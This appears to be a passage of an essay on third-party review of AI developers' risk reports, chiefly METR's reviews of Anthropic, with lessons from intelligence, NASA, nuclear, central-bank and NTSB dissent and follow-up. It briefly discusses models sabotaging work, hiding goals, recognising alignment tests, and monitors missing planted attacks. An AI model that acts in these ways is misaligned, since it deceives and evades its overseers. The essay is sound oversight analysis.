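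METR also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff and made few testable predictions about long tasks.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied on the survey again in its wider February risk report, where it claimed that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that the model was not close to automating AI research, and that signs of automation there would give early warning for other fields. The model had scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so the company's case depended largely on the opinions of the survey's 16 respondents.

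For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the survey questions, some results from its internal monitoring and an internal review. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, which few people would call very low, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them thought it likely.

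The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the label above the key question referred to abilities the company did not expect to see. Even so, three employees first answered that a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

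METR wrote in March that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, but one of them had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not say. The error was small, but METR learned of it from Anthropic only because it was examining the same survey a second time for its May review.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of AI research, when AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. METR added that Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would provide early warning for fields such as biology, though METR thought the claim was probably true.

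METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate research. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of public use to rely on, and it will never have them for a model it keeps internal.

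### Why METR published two versions

METR's two spring 2026 reviews, one on sabotage and one on automated research, each have two versions. One version covers Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the other covers a revision of that report.

| Subject and dates | What METR withdrew | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6; reports of 11 February and 3 March | 2 significant issues, 6 minor ones, and 1 that private correspondence had already settled | Whether the alignment tests could catch hidden goals; whether Anthropic had shown the limits of the model's abilities |
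| Automated research; report as of 27 April and its expected revision | 1 significant issue (the missing survey answer) and 1 minor issue | The survey's design; AI research as an early warning; dangerous acceleration without full automation |

Anthropic's March revision addressed two substantive complaints in METR's review of the February text, and METR withdrew both. METR had objected that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could produce them too. It had also asked Anthropic to specify, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. On the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, METR raised its rating of the reasoning from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient" and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree". Its ratings of the other claims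 stayed the same.

The May corrections were narrower. METR expected Anthropic to state that one employee had never answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements in the survey question. On that basis, METR raised its rating for the presentation of the evidence before the public report had changed, but kept its main criticisms of the reasoning. It promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

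METR recommends that readers use the review of the original sabotage report, and gives the same advice about the research section. This seems right, because the original review shows how carefully the company argued before an outsider objected. That is the best available guide to the parts of its reports that no outsider checks. For example, METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. If only the review of the revised report were public, a company could submit a careless draft, let the reviewer correct it and receive a good rating.

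The revised version is still worth keeping, because a company that gets no credit for corrections has less reason to make them. Comparing the two versions also shows later reviewers which objections Anthropic answered and which it did not. If the survey appears in a future risk report with the same answer options, reviewers can point out that METR criticised those options in May 2026.

### The autumn reviews

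In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", up from "very low" in February, The Next Web reported. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of the August report covering this risk for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

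In May METR thought Anthropic's evidence was too thin to support a reassuring conclusion. In November it challenged one of Anthropic's conclusions as well as its reasoning, judging that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that the public August report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

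In reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR and said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. Scripps News also reports some disagreement within METR's team over its finding that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. Evaluators rarely admit such disagreement in public. Listing each researcher's estimate would have been even more useful, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give.

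### One reviewer and a willing company

METR carried out all of these reviews with Anthropic's cooperation. A company with a much weaker safety case would have had less reason to invite METR, so the reviews cannot show how common weak safety cases are across the industry. They also do not show what METR could discover at a company that wanted to mislead it.

The veto raises another doubt because the public sees only the reviews that Anthropic allowed to be published. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was working on both spring 2026 reviews, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. It would have been harder for them to notice if a reviewer had softened a sentence to avoid a veto. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, and the terms in its November review mention only a right to redact.

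Repeated criticism from a single reviewer is hard to interpret. METR worried in both sabotage reviews that models could recognise alignment tests. This may mean that Anthropic failed to fix a real weakness, or that METR is especially interested in that problem. A second evaluator with the same files could help settle this, provided the two were free to publish their differences, as the AI Evaluator Forum has asked. Anthropic published a second review of the pilot report beside METR's, but its own employees wrote it.

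### Expert panels and their averages

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies without needing their permission. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine AI companies in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The panel also graded xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which did not answer. This approach covers more companies, but the evidence is shallower because, unlike METR, the panel could not read internal documents.

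The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Anthropic's average for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster, was a D+, worth 1.3 points on the index's scale. Seven experts would produce that average if they all gave a D+, but also if three gave a B−, one gave a D and three gave an F. In the second case, the panel would be divided almost evenly between experts who thought the company was doing fairly well and experts who thought it was failing.

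The experts also wrote justifications, some of which the institute quotes anonymously. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, so two could agree on all the facts and still give different grades. Confidentiality may help academics be frank about companies whose cooperation they need. The institute could keep that benefit and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each area, which would show where the panel was divided.

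The International AI Safety Report covers the science of AI risk in general. About a hundred experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by about thirty governments and several international bodies. It records disagreement in the main text. The January 2025 edition set out three opinions on whether people might lose control of AI: some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The contributors also said in the foreword that they disagreed on several questions, large and small.

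This gives readers a range of opinion that an average would hide. But readers cannot tell how many experts held each of the three views, or who those experts were, so they cannot check any expert's record later. That is less of a problem for a survey of the science than for an audit, since the experts in a survey do not have to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use.

### The OpenAI dismissals

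Dissent is riskier for a company's own employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), all three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators.

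Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the company gave this reason verbally and did not specify which communications were the problem. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni recalled being told in an exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it.

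For months, Korbak had warned colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Korbak suspected that these warnings were the real reason for the dismissal and that contact with evaluators was a pretext.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It did not explain what the breach was, and said a public back-and-forth would not be productive. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had heard from people familiar with the matter that the three were accused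 of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employee can be a valuable critic and also break a reasonable rule, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing private information. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI handled the firing badly even if it had good grounds for it. Colleagues who do not know which conversations led to the firing may avoid any that could have. In their letter, the three warned that this was already happening.

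The three also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to pull back from METR. OpenAI maintained the relationship and announced a new agreement with METR in November. Future disputes would be easier to settle if companies gave each employee who deals with an evaluator a written list of what they may share, and kept a log of what they shared. Someone independent of management could then compare the list and the log without publishing either.

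## What recorded dissent achieved in other fields

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, so it is too early to know whether its objections will prevent any harm. Other fields have recorded dissent for decades, and the results of some of that dissent are known.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can add its own view. In September 2002, while Congress was debating war with Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies had not assessed those programmes in depth since December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's later inquiry. The agencies finished the new estimate by 1 October.

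Most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The declassified summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), shows how much they relied on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. They thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, disagreed. It thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many, had tested them in the wrong way for centrifuges and had made little effort to hide the purchases. Without the tubes as evidence, INR saw no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme, and it refused to guess when Iraq might have a bomb.

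INR relied partly on technical experts at the Department of Energy, who also thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. Yet the Department of Energy agreed with the majority's main conclusion, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. A count of agencies for and against that conclusion would have hidden that the government's own enrichment experts rejected a central piece of the evidence. This is a good argument for recording votes on each claim.

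After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991 and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. INR had been right about both. But it had believed that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort, and had not dissented from the false judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The agencies gave INR's main dissent a prominent place. The first paragraph of the summary pointed to it, and the full text came at the end. They handled another of INR's doubts much worse. Page 24 of the estimate described reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but INR's view that these reports were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, in an annex about the aluminium tubes. The Senate committee later concluded that INR's view had ended up in the annex by accident, partly because the agencies were in a hurry.

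The public saw even less. On 4 October the director of central intelligence released an unclassified paper, which the agencies also meant to answer requests from Congress for a public version of the estimate, according to the Senate committee's chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The committee's *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate* compares the two texts. The classified version began with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes and ended the paragraph by pointing to INR's view. The public version dropped "We judge that" and the reference to INR, so it presented an opinion as fact. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not identify those specialists.

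Congress authorised the war a week later. Members could read the classified estimate under guard, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary. White House officials said in 2003 that neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had read the whole document. By then Bush had repeated the African uranium claim in the State of the Union address, and the White House had admitted that the claim should not have been in the speech.

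More careful reading would probably have kept the uranium claim out of the speech. It might not have prevented the war, since most agencies supported the main conclusion and the administration had other reasons for invading.

Since 2004, Congress has required estimates to present and explain alternative conclusions and to separate the underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions. A directive first issued in 2007 sets standards for analysts across the agencies, and its current version requires them to point out significant disagreements to readers and explain changes from earlier judgements. These rules address only part of what went wrong, because INR's dissent was already in the estimate and the greater failures were in the public version and among the readers.

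Public versions have sometimes improved since then. In August 2021 the agencies published a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure to an animal, with low confidence. One agency leaned towards a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and three were undecided. The summary did not name the agencies, but it made their disagreement and uncertainty public.

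### Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report

The reviews of NASA's space shuttle include three well-known dissents, so we can check whether later reviewers used the earlier ones.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and he wrote a separate account of the shuttle's reliability. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, pressed him to tone it down, and Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left it out, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. The commission agreed to print it as an appendix. The main report came out first, but Feynman made sure that reporters heard his criticism, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*.

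NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Because the appendix included numbers, later events could test it. NASA flew the shuttle 110 more times after Challenger and lost one, Columbia, in 2003. The engineers' figure implies about 1.1 losses over that many flights, while the managers' figure implies about a 0.1 per cent chance of losing even one. The test is rough, since NASA modified the shuttle after each accident, but the engineers' figure was almost certainly closer.

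Feynman's appendix was right and became one of the most famous parts of the Challenger report, but NASA did not fix the problem it described. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had made little or no progress in two decades towards integrated, independent analysis of the shuttle's risks.

### Deal's supplement to the Columbia report

The Columbia board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to meet before the next flight, and 27 "observations" about problems that had not caused the accident. Duane Deal, a board member and Air Force brigadier general, feared that NASA would ignore the observations, as it had ignored stronger advice before.

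The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003) includes Deal's response as a supplement with 14 recommendations. Several upgraded board observations to recommendations. Deal also wanted more attention to quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who had described a manager threatening staff for making unscheduled checks. Four other board members helped with the text, including Sally Ride, who had served on the Challenger commission.

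The supplement started as a minority opinion, but Lawrence Journal-World's *Columbia investigator says report didn't go far enough* reports that Deal told the Associated Press it was not a dissent. In the same interview, he complained that the final report had buried, downplayed or dropped some issues. The board printed the supplement with a notice that its first volume took precedence in any conflict, so NASA had no formal duty to act on the supplement.

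NASA answered it anyway, giving initial responses within about three months (NASA 2004). The final edition of the plan (NASA 2007) covers all 14 recommendations. For nine of them, NASA mainly referred readers to its answers to the board's own observations or to steps it had already planned.

The rings that attach the booster rockets to the shuttle's fuel tank were supposed to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load NASA expected. Shortly before Columbia's last flight, tests found that some ring material was weaker than the design required, and a manager waived the safety margin. Deal attributed the waiver to the launch schedule. He wanted NASA to restore the margin and replace all the deficient material.

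In March 2004 NASA approved money for seven sets of new rings to replace the low-strength ones, and the new rings first flew in September 2006. Before then, NASA flew two missions with low-strength rings, having used hardness tests, inspections and a more detailed calculation to show that they met the margin after all. The rings held, though this may not have satisfied Deal, who had called NASA's reliance on flawed analysis "endemic".

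It is hard to know how much credit Deal deserves. The board made almost exactly the same request in its observation about the rings, and NASA responded to all 27 observations. The supplement may have made NASA take them more seriously, or Deal may have been too pessimistic. Some of the responses also did not last. After the board called for statistical checks of a contractor's work, NASA and the contractor ran a joint sampling programme. NASA later ended it because the results looked stable, though it kept some checks on paperwork. Checking only whether NASA had closed the item would not have revealed this change.

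### Seven members of the 2005 task group

NASA set up a 25-member task group to check its progress before the next launch. In an interim report, the group (Return to Flight Task Group, 2004) explained that it would judge only how NASA carried out the 15 urgent recommendations, not whether the next flight was safe.

The group reported no "show-stopping" concerns before the launch and found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*). The other three were among the hardest, since they involved stopping the fuel tank from shedding debris, toughening the shuttle against it and repairing damage in orbit.

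NASA had also asked members for personal observations. Spaceflight Now reported that seventeen members contributed a total of 28 pages, and that a group of seven wrote more than two thirds of them. The seven thought that the verdicts on individual recommendations, which they did not dispute, gave too good an impression of the whole effort.

They complained mainly about false deadlines. NASA had moved the launch date more than ten times after the accident, usually to a date only months away. Engineers therefore chose whatever they could finish quickly, and several said they would have chosen differently if they had known they had two years. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) describes one case in which the team modifying the fuel tank had to limit debris impacts to 1,500 foot-pounds of energy, a figure from models nobody had verified. Later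 tests showed that the shuttle's heat-resistant panels could not reliably survive such an impact, but by then the team had already modified the tanks.

The seven also objected when officials called the new tank the "safest ever", because NASA had not measured how safe the old or new tanks were. They wrote this before Discovery launched on 26 July 2005. Discovery then shed several unexpectedly large pieces of foam, at a point in the flight when they posed little danger. NASA did not fly another shuttle for almost a year.

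But the public did not see the observations until 17 August, three weeks after the launch. Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) notes that Discovery had by then been back on Earth for eight days. The task group disbanded the same day, as *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reports, so it could not press NASA for a reply. NASA later removed the part of the tank that had shed the largest piece of foam, but it would almost certainly have done so without the dissent, because it had pictures of the foam coming off.

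Later reviewers took some account of the earlier dissents. The Columbia board's staff examined more than 50 reports written since Challenger, and the seven quoted Feynman's appendix by name. Deal's supplement was harder for the next review to act on. Deal had urged the board to make a review of Kennedy's inspection programme a condition for the next flight, but the board did not, so the task group had no mandate to check it. An AI reviewer whose contract covers only last year's official recommendations would have the same problem, so the contract should also list last year's dissents.

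### A right to an answer in nuclear regulation

Feynman had to threaten to resign before the Challenger commission would print his appendix. Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, have a standing procedure for dissent. An employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, usually of three people, reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest people for one of the seats. The panel reports to the director of the relevant office, who decides the case, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official. Staff can also decline to endorse a document before the agency approves it, and give their reasons.

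The procedure guarantees an answer, but the answer can take years. In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, warned about cracks in steam generator tubes, which keep a reactor's radioactive water apart from the steam that drives the turbine. The agency was preparing to let plants run with some cracked tubes. In February 2000 a tube failed at the Indian Point 2 plant near New York City, but the failure did not harm the public. A year later, a panel of the agency's independent safety advisers concluded that the agency's general approach could protect the public, but that several of Hopenfeld's points needed more research. The agency added those points to its work plan almost ten years after Hopenfeld first raised the issue.

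Other dissenters have lost, including Michael Peck, a former chief on-site inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant. In 2013 he argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults to the standard its licence required. The panel and the director disagreed, and he lost an appeal in 2014. No large earthquake has tested the plant since, so his defeat does not show who was right about the danger.

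The office director who decides a case may also be responsible for the policy in dispute. Peck's case, for example, went to the head of the office that regulates reactors, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. The three-person panel reduces this conflict of interest, but an outside decision-maker would reduce it more.

Agency policy forbids retaliation, but in a 2018 internal study some employees said that raising differing views had hurt their careers. Such reports do not prove retaliation, since a poor appraisal may have other causes and people with a grievance may be more likely to take part. But if colleagues believe the reports, they will keep quiet whether or not the reports are true. In 2016 seven of the agency's own engineers raised an electrical safety problem through a petition process meant for the public. A company that offers its staff a formal way to dissent should therefore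 regularly ask them whether they would dare to use it.

### Do minority votes predict interest rates?

Central banks provide better evidence because their committees vote often, on the same kind of question, and many of them publish every vote. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, who each vote for the interest rate they prefer. In a 2004 study, the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen tested whether the minority's votes helped to predict what the committee would do next. The test works like this:

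1. Take the rate that each member voted for and calculate the average.
2. Subtract the rate that the committee actually set. Gerlach-Kristen called the difference the "skew".
3. Check whether the skew at one meeting predicts the change in the rate at later ones.

Suppose the committee sets the rate at 4 per cent, with six members voting for 4 and three for 4.25. The average vote is about 4.08 per cent, so the skew is about +0.08 percentage points. If minority votes help predict rate changes, a rise should now be more likely than after a unanimous vote for 4 per cent.

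Gerlach-Kristen found that a positive skew in the votes tended to come before rises in interest rates and a negative one before cuts, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected. The dissenters' votes therefore contained information that traders did not have. A 2012 study by Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal found the same pattern in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and Britain. In their model, votes are informative only if members judge the evidence fairly independently, because if everyone follows the chair, the votes reveal little beyond what the chair thinks.

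The result holds on average, but individual dissents can mislead. In August 2008 the Bank of England held its rate at 5 per cent by seven votes to two. David Blanchflower wanted a quarter-point cut and Tim Besley wanted a quarter-point rise, so the skew was zero. The financial crisis worsened within weeks, and by March 2009 the committee had cut the rate to 0.5 per cent.

From June 2010 another member, Andrew Sentance, voted to raise the rate at every meeting for a year, and two colleagues joined him early in 2011. The committee kept the rate unchanged until more than five years after Sentance left, and then cut it.

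Dissent can also predict a committee's later decisions without being right. Central banks tend to change rates in small steps, so a minority may simply react faster to news that everyone has seen. If the majority adopts the minority's position two months later, that does not show that the economy needed the change. An AI panel could have the same pattern if one member was always first to notice a worry that later spread to the others. To find out whether the worry was justified, the panel would have to compare votes with incidents or later test results.

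It would also need many votes. The Bank's committee met every month in the period that Gerlach-Kristen studied, so a few years provided dozens of comparable decisions. A panel that gives one verdict a year would need decades to produce as many. Recording votes on 20 separate claims each year would help, but it would provide less than 20 times as much information, because a member who doubts one safeguard will often doubt others.

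### The IPCC's search for consensus

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, takes nearly the opposite approach. Under its rules, it must make every effort to reach consensus. Scientists write the reports, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors present. If they cannot agree, they must explain their differing views, which the panel records on request. Scientific disagreements go in the report itself, where appropriate, and disagreements about policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting.

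A government that approved every line of an IPCC summary cannot easily dismiss it later, which gives the summary unusual authority. But critics argue that line-by-line approval also makes the reports too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The authors left out a possible speeding up of ice sheet flow because they thought the research did not support a number. They explained the omission, but many readers probably remembered only the range.

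In 2007 *The Limits of Consensus*, by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, argued that the IPCC's search for agreement had led it to play down less certain but more dangerous possibilities. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared past projections with later observations and suggested that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this to scientific norms such as restraint as well as to the IPCC's procedures, so a rule for recording dissent might not have removed the bias.

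The IPCC has since presented an extreme possibility without endorsing it. In 2021 it projected a likely sea-level rise of 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100 across its scenarios, and added that it could not rule out almost 2 metres if emissions were very high. An AI panel could do the same when most members think a disaster is unlikely but none can rule it out.

Consensus does not always produce caution, though. In 2007 the IPCC also wrote that Himalayan glaciers could very likely disappear by 2035, a badly wrong claim that it withdrew in 2010. The Japanese government had asked during the review how certain the claim was, but the authors left it largely unchanged. Outsiders could discover this because the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Those comments provide some of the benefits of recorded dissent, although few people read them until something has gone wrong.

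### Why famous dissents mislead

The dissents about Iraq and the shuttle are weak evidence that dissenters are reliable in general. People study the Iraq estimate because the majority was wrong, and when the majority is wrong, anyone who disagrees has a good chance of being right. Estimates in which the majority was right and a dissenting agency was wrong get much less attention.

Suppose reviewers file 100 dissents and 10 turn out to be right. Most of those 10 come before a disaster, so journalists and investigators find 9 of them. The other 90 are wrong, and people forget all but one:

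| | All dissents | Dissents people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong | 90 | 1 |
| Share that were right | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |

Dissenters are right one time in ten, but someone who learned about dissent from the famous cases would think the rate was nine in ten.

Mistaken dissents can also do harm. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. Team B thought the agency was far too relaxed about the Soviet threat. It predicted, for example, that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Its views still helped build support for higher military spending.

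Successful dissents may be forgotten too. If NASA replaced the weak rings partly because of Deal, and no ring ever failed, then no accident drew public attention to Deal's dissent. The public record therefore over-represents dissents that were right and had no effect, which can make dissent look both more accurate and less useful than it is.

A complete record avoids most of these problems. It would include every vote, including unanimous ones, with the reasons and what happened afterwards. The Bank of England's record comes close, and it includes both Besley's vote to raise interest rates and Blanchflower's vote to cut them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public files are less complete, because the agency normally releases a case only if the employee who raised it wants it released.

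With a full record, a panel could also compare how often its unanimous and divided verdicts are wrong, which is more useful than knowing how often dissenters are right. Suppose 2 per cent of its unanimous verdicts and 10 per cent of its divided verdicts later prove wrong. Dissenters would still usually be mistaken, but a divided verdict would be five times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one. If checking a disputed claim costs $50,000 and an undetected error costs $2 million on average, checking 100 divided verdicts would cost $5 million and could prevent $20 million in losses, assuming the checks found every error. The checks would still be worth the money if they found only a third of the errors.

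## What must happen after a finding

Rechecking a disputed claim is worth the money only if somebody acts on the result. An audit can have five kinds of consequence, and most oversight schemes combine two or three of them.

### Five consequences, from weakest to strongest

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitor misses a quarter of the attacks planted to test it.

The weakest consequence is publication alone. Customers, journalists and investors read the finding, and the developer may fix the monitor to avoid losing business. But few people choose a chatbot for the quality of its maker's internal monitoring, so the developer may prefer to wait until the news coverage ends.

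A duty to answer is a little stronger. The developer must state in writing what it will do about the monitor, or why it will do nothing. A developer that doesn't reply is in breach, and everyone can read the reason it gives, even a poor one. However, it can satisfy the duty by promising to explore its options.

A tracked deadline makes a developer's promise to fix a problem testable. For example, the developer might agree to bring the miss rate below 5 per cent by 1 June, and on 2 June an outsider would repeat the test and publish the result. This fails if the target is vague or if the developer certifies its own repair. A deadline can also be too tight, as NASA's engineers found when they chose whatever fix they could finish before the next launch date.

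If the company misses the deadline for fixing a problem, the auditor can escalate the finding to the company's board or to a regulator. Directors can overrule the executive who neglected the problem, and a regulator may be able to impose a fine. But the directors may want the product on sale as much as the executive does, and the regulator may have nobody free to take the case.

Finally, someone may have the power to halt the system, or the risky part of it, until the developer fixes the monitor. A halt works even if the developer rejects the finding. It also does the most damage when the finding is wrong, so whoever holds the power will hesitate to use it.

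### Getting a dissent onto the list

All five consequences depend on a list of findings, which the majority of the panel normally writes. A company can ignore a dissent at the back of the report unless the rules require the dissent to be listed too.

It seems better to give dissents weaker consequences than majority findings, because otherwise one stubborn reviewer could order repairs that four colleagues thought pointless. A majority finding would require a repair by a deadline, while a dissent would require a written answer and, where possible, a test by a set date that could show who was right. If the test supported the dissenter, the dissent would become a finding with its own repair deadline.

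If a dissent favours the company, the company should still have to answer the majority.

Someone other than the company also needs to judge whether its answers are adequate. NASA mostly answered Duane Deal by pointing to replies or plans it already had, and an organization that receives a dissent is badly placed to decide whether its own answer is enough.

### The transport safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. It relies on tracking them, usually for several years, and has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The board classifies each response, and these are the main classes:

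| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans something else that would achieve the same aim |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board asks it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
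| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has not, and the board has stopped pressing |

The NTSB can also close a recommendation because a better one has replaced it or because it no longer applies, for instance when a company goes out of business. The board decides the status in every case, so an airline cannot close a recommendation by announcing that it has fixed the problem.

In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 131 recommendations. It recorded 67 closures as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable that year, so about 88 per cent were favourable. The board counts closures once for each recipient, and many will have concerned recommendations from earlier years. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that the rate stayed between 80 and 83 per cent from 1988 to 2008.

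This is an impressive record for a body that cannot give orders, though the rates somewhat overstate its success. A recommendation that a recipient has stalled for ten years may still be open, in which case the 2025 comparison doesn't count it for or against the board. The board could also raise its rate by recommending easy changes, although there is no sign that it does.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has been harder to persuade. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of data, in which 1,396 of the board's 1,752 aviation recommendations went to the FAA. Nearly a quarter of those ended with an unacceptable response or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three had an unacceptable response.

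*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the board's yearly report to Congress to list every recommendation to the transport secretary or the head of the Coast Guard that the board closed as unacceptable in the past 12 months, with any explanation from either side. AI reviewers could copy this practice with little effort. It records each refusal as a disagreement between the reviewer and the reviewed, and sends it to people who can change the law.

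The board's pace would suit AI less well. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing, which had let part of the tail controls separate. The manufacturer now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle that part. The board closed the recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. A frontier developer might replace its main model several times in that period.

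Even a famous disaster does not guarantee that safety recommendations will be acted on quickly. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 50 recommendations. Six months after the final report, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was no closer to fixing many of the gaps. Congress had acted on some of them but left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

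### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, so it has more formal power than the NTSB over these small matters. On larger questions of policy it can only make recommendations, as the NTSB does, but Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) puts 74 per cent of 317 recommendations in a favourable group, which Meta had implemented, was working on or described as something it already did. The detailed counts, from August 2025, add up to 315:

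| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19 per cent |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15 per cent |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28 per cent |
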